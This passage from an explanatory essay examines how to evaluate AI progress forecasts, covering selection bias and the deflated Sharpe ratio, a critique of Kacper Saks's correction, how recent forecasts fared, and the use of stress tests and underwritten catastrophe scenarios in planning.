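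Even this version uses some hindsight. The ECI was not available in June 2024, and Epoch AI estimated early models' scores partly from later data. A forecaster who changes the rule after seeing the table and reruns it would also be fitting the rule to the quarters meant to test it.

### The best of many models

The more models an analyst tries, the better the best one looks, even if none of them is any good. A useless model has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent useless models passes.

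In *The Validation Crisis* (2026), Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, describes encountering six or seven strategies that had spectacular past returns but failed proper validation. He also cites a 2016 study by Harvey, Liu and Zhu of hundreds of published predictors of share returns. Many of these are no longer statistically significant once the threshold accounts for the number of predictors that researchers tried.

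In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If an analyst tries $N$ independent strategies with no skill, the best one has an expected Sharpe ratio of about

$$S_0 = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

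where $s$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across strategies, $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$. The deflated ratio is the probability that a strategy with an observed ratio $S$ over $T$ periods has real skill beyond what the search would produce. For normally distributed returns,

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1+S^2/2}}\right)$$

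The full formula also adjusts for skewed and fat-tailed returns.

Suppose an analyst tests 40 worthless strategies on twelve months of returns. Chance alone gives their monthly Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the best of them should reach about 0.66. That is about 2.3 annualized, which would be excellent for a real fund. For 95% confidence, the analyst needs a monthly ratio of 0.53 after testing one strategy, but about 1.35 after picking the best of 40.

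The correction is smaller if the forecasting models resemble each other. If eight forecasting curves are equally good and their scores are independent, the best score should be about 1.4 standard deviations above average by luck alone. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, because all the curves are fitted to the same few AI models, the best score should be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the effective number of independent trials, which can be far below the number of curves tried.

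A related method estimates how often choosing the model that did best on past data leads to a poor choice. The analyst divides the record into blocks, picks the best model on half of them, checks whether it falls below the median model on the other half, and repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The share of splits in which the chosen model falls below the median is the probability of backtest overfitting. Saks points out that this method doesn't transfer directly to AI forecasts, because the blocks are not interchangeable when a forecast from 2025 draws on evidence that one from 2020 could not have used.

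### Saks's deflated forecasts

Saks's self-published book is the most direct attempt to apply these corrections to AI forecasting. Saks argues that forecasters choose among many possible models, seldom disclose how many, and report intervals that ignore the choice. One of the book's main examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which adds up trends in computing power, algorithms and other improvements, and projects that AI will do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how many other ways of adding up progress he considered. METR does much better here because it varied its method 10,000 times and published the resulting range.

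Saks calculates a deflated Sharpe ratio for each forecast and widens the reported interval by

$$1 + d, \qquad d = 1 - DSR$$

The full method then widens the interval by another 20% or so and shifts it about four months later, mainly to allow for European regulation delaying the use of new AI systems.

| Forecast | Assumed trials | Widening for the search | Full widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | 36 | 1.285 | 1.54 |
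| Cotra (2020) | 35 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Cotra (2022) | 73 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Davidson (2023) | 222 | 1.69 | 2.02 |

Before calculating any of this, Saks registered a prediction that the search correction would widen Aschenbrenner's interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks reports the failure prominently and attributes it to an overconfident guess, but the prediction could not have come true. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability, so $d$ cannot exceed 1, and the formula therefore limits the widening to a factor of 2 for any forecast.

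The figure of 1.285 also depends on inputs that Saks had to assume. Aschenbrenner gave no interval, so Saks constructed one, from 2025 to 2029. Saks also gives all four forecasts the same Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over twelve observations, so the differences between them in the table come only from the assumed number of trials. For Aschenbrenner, Saks puts that number between 7 and 189 and uses the geometric mean. The widening would be 1.03 with 7 trials and 1.66 with 189.

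The calculation also implicitly sets $s$, the standard deviation of Sharpe ratios across trials, at 1, and this assumption matters even more. Twelve observations of pure noise would give about 0.3, as in the example of the 40 strategies. With that value, the widening for Aschenbrenner falls from 1.285 to about 1.001, so the correction almost disappears. A forecaster could justify a larger $s$ by showing how much the rejected models differed, but nobody has a list of them.

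The formula also assumes independent returns, but good and bad years for AI progress may come in runs. Saks tried to correct for this by resampling the data in blocks, and tested the method in simulations. The method needed about 20 observations to meet Saks's standard when successive values had a correlation of 0.3, about 50 at 0.5 and more than 60 at 0.7. The forecasts have only twelve observations, so Saks labels the results speculative.

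The assumption of stationarity is a harder problem, because correcting for the number of models tried does not help a forecaster predict a change in the pace of progress. A forecaster who tried only one model in early 2024 would have needed no such correction and would still have missed the acceleration.

The direction of Saks's search correction is also doubtful. It moves only the late end of the interval, which assumes that forecasters err towards dates that are too early. A fund that picks its best backtest always errs towards overstating its returns, but a forecaster who picks among models of AI progress may end up with a date that is too early or too late.

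Saks's practical advice is more persuasive than the formula. Saks advises forecasters to register an exact forecast before the outcome is known, along with their method, the alternatives they considered and a rule for deciding whether they were right. This doesn't depend on the Sharpe ratio or a guess at the number of trials, and it would provide the records a real backtest needs.

### How forecasts have done

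Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, an error that Saks's correction does not allow for. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

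| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
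| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

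Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, compared with an actual 40.7%. The median forecast was almost 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a stated probability for each prediction, we can't tell whether this 48% hit rate is good or bad.

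Todd's review was also more likely to catch forecasts that were too low, because it came before the December deadline. If a forecaster predicts 32% by December and the score reaches 94% in September, the error is already clear, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown wrong until December. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

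### A low centre, a narrow interval or a thin tail

A forecaster can go wrong by setting the centre of the forecast too low, making the interval too narrow, or giving too little probability to extremes. The first two errors produce different patterns of misses. Suppose the forecaster reports a normal distribution with a 90% interval, so 5% of outcomes should fall above it and 5% below.

| What is wrong | Outcomes above the median | Above the interval | Below the interval |
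|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Centre too low by one standard deviation | 84% | 26% | 0.4% |
| True spread twice as large | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Both | 69% | 37% | 9% |

The forecast errors look most like the result of central estimates that were too low. Most of the outcomes Todd reviewed were above the forecasts, and in both of Todd's clear misses, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, progress was faster than forecast.

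Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Second, Todd underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. Going from 2% to 4% adds only two percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

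There is also some evidence that the intervals were too narrow. A forecaster split between two paces of progress should report an interval that covers both, but the FrontierMath outcome fell outside Todd's interval. Either the interval was too narrow for Todd's own uncertainty, or mathematics advanced faster than the trend in general capability.

Two misses in five forecasts are weak evidence by themselves. If Todd's intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes, the probability of at least two misses by chance would be 8%, or 26% for 80% intervals. The forecasts also aren't independent, since one burst of progress in reasoning models would raise scores in both mathematics and programming. The misses may therefore agree largely because of a single surprise about the pace of progress.

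The shape of the tail is much harder to judge from these results, even those of the mathematics survey. A researcher who expects a breakthrough at a constant rate, with a median of 2054, gives it a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026. One such event doesn't prove that the tail was too thin, and Todd's 7% wasn't absurd either. Forecasters would need many resolved predictions of rare events to find out whether events they give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time.

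The two kinds of error need different remedies. If the centre is too low, a fatter tail helps somewhat, but it leaves the median wrong and makes the forecast vague in the other direction. Moving the centre to the recent trend, with some weight on a further acceleration, fixes the cause. Todd had moved his centre to the recent trend by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since.

### Stress tests

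Banks use stress tests, which don't require a probability, when data on extreme events are too sparse to estimate one. They choose a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession, work out its effect on everything they hold, and check whether they would still have enough capital. Touzet and colleagues note that bank supervisors, including the US Federal Reserve, require regular stress tests alongside probabilistic measures such as value-at-risk.

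The same combination is common in other fields. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme goes further and excludes probabilities from submarine certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead show through tests and inspections that the hull will stay watertight.

An AI developer can test its own response, although it can't test a future model in this way. Suppose a model has just passed a safety test, the next test is three months away, and new safeguards would take four months after that. The developer is then exposed for seven months. Suppose also that the dangerous level is 12 ECI points above the present model and that progress is normally 15.5 points a year.

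| Scenario | Gain before the safeguards are ready | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 9.0 points | Pass |
| One-off jump of 6 points | 15.0 points | Fail |
| Pace doubles | 18.1 points | Fail |
| Safeguards take seven months, not four | 12.9 points | Fail |

A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works backward to its possible causes. The plan looked safe under normal progress, but a jump of 3.0 points, a pace of 20.6 points a year, or a 2.3-month delay in installing the safeguards would each be enough to make it fail. These are small disturbances, given that the frontier gained 12.6 points in the second half of 2024 alone and software projects are often more than two months late.

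The planner can reach that conclusion without estimating a tail index or a jump rate. A reverse test also shows which remedy works. Testing every month instead of every three months would shorten the exposure to five months, and the plan could then absorb a jump of 5.5 points.

A stress test can't be used to determine how much to spend on protection. A developer could always imagine a jump of 30 points, which no plan could handle. To decide whether to spend any money preparing for that scenario, someone has to judge at least roughly how likely it is.

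### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add those judgments. It is based on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in the centre of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but these details let insurers work out which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

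For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed account of a catastrophe and send it to experienced underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The underwriters would also watch real events and update their estimates. The agency would combine their answers into a risk estimate, publish it with the story, and write the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, which should help prevent a vivid story from inflating the probability estimates.

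They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. If catastrophes of type $k$ arrive at a rate $\lambda_k$ and cause an average loss $\xi_k$, the expected loss per year is

$$\sum_{\text{observed}} \lambda_k \xi_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \lambda_k \xi_k + \sum_{\text{unimagined}} \lambda_k \xi_k$$

An estimate based only on history covers the first sum. Taleb calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, in which people assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Each new scenario moves a possible event from the third sum to the second, where underwriters can quantify it.

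Planners could use the same procedure for jumps in capability. Suppose a planner estimates from the historical record that large jumps occur at a rate of 0.05 a year, then considers two further causes. Experts put the rate at 0.03 a year for a sudden release of research that companies had held back under a limit, and at 0.02 a year for a breakthrough in automated AI research. With these assumed rates, adding the two causes raises the chance of at least one jump in the next two years from 10% to 18%.

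The sum is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap. If the breakthrough in automated research is also what makes companies release their stored work, the planner has partly counted one event twice. Adding detail to a story can also make it feel more believable even though it makes the story less likely. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 3%. Carpenter and colleagues expect structured scenarios to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters have to give implausible stories a low probability.

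### The limits of imagination

One objection to scenarios is that they reflect what their writers can imagine. Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every route to harm from a technology as general as AI. The nuclear industry learned this in 1979 at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the industry's fixed list of accidents had not captured well. Carpenter and colleagues likewise criticize safety tests for AI models for covering only the dangers that evaluators have thought of.

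Their reply is that repeated speculation, by people and by AI systems, reduces the number of unimagined events faster than waiting for disasters would. This seems right, since relying on history alone would leave out anything that hasn't happened before. It is less convincing if the scenarios all come from similar people or from AI models trained on the same text, because they may then share the same blind spots. The nuclear industry addressed this problem by combining its fixed scenarios with a systematic search through thousands of possible accident sequences.

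Imagined scenarios have also compared well with other forecasts. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a detailed story about rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, among the most accurate forecasts of its period, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace. Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he has since evaluated it. Such checks are useful, but readers tend to remember the scenarios that came close, which creates the same selection bias as picking the best of forty strategies.

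Reverse stress tests depend less on imagination because they can leave the cause unspecified. In the example, the safeguards come too late if capability rises by 12 points in seven months, whether the cause is a new algorithm, a larger training run or a model that rivals had kept secret. The developer can shorten its response time without knowing the cause. Imagination matters more for harms that need a specific defence, such as a new kind of cyberattack, because the developer has to think of the attack before it can prepare for it.
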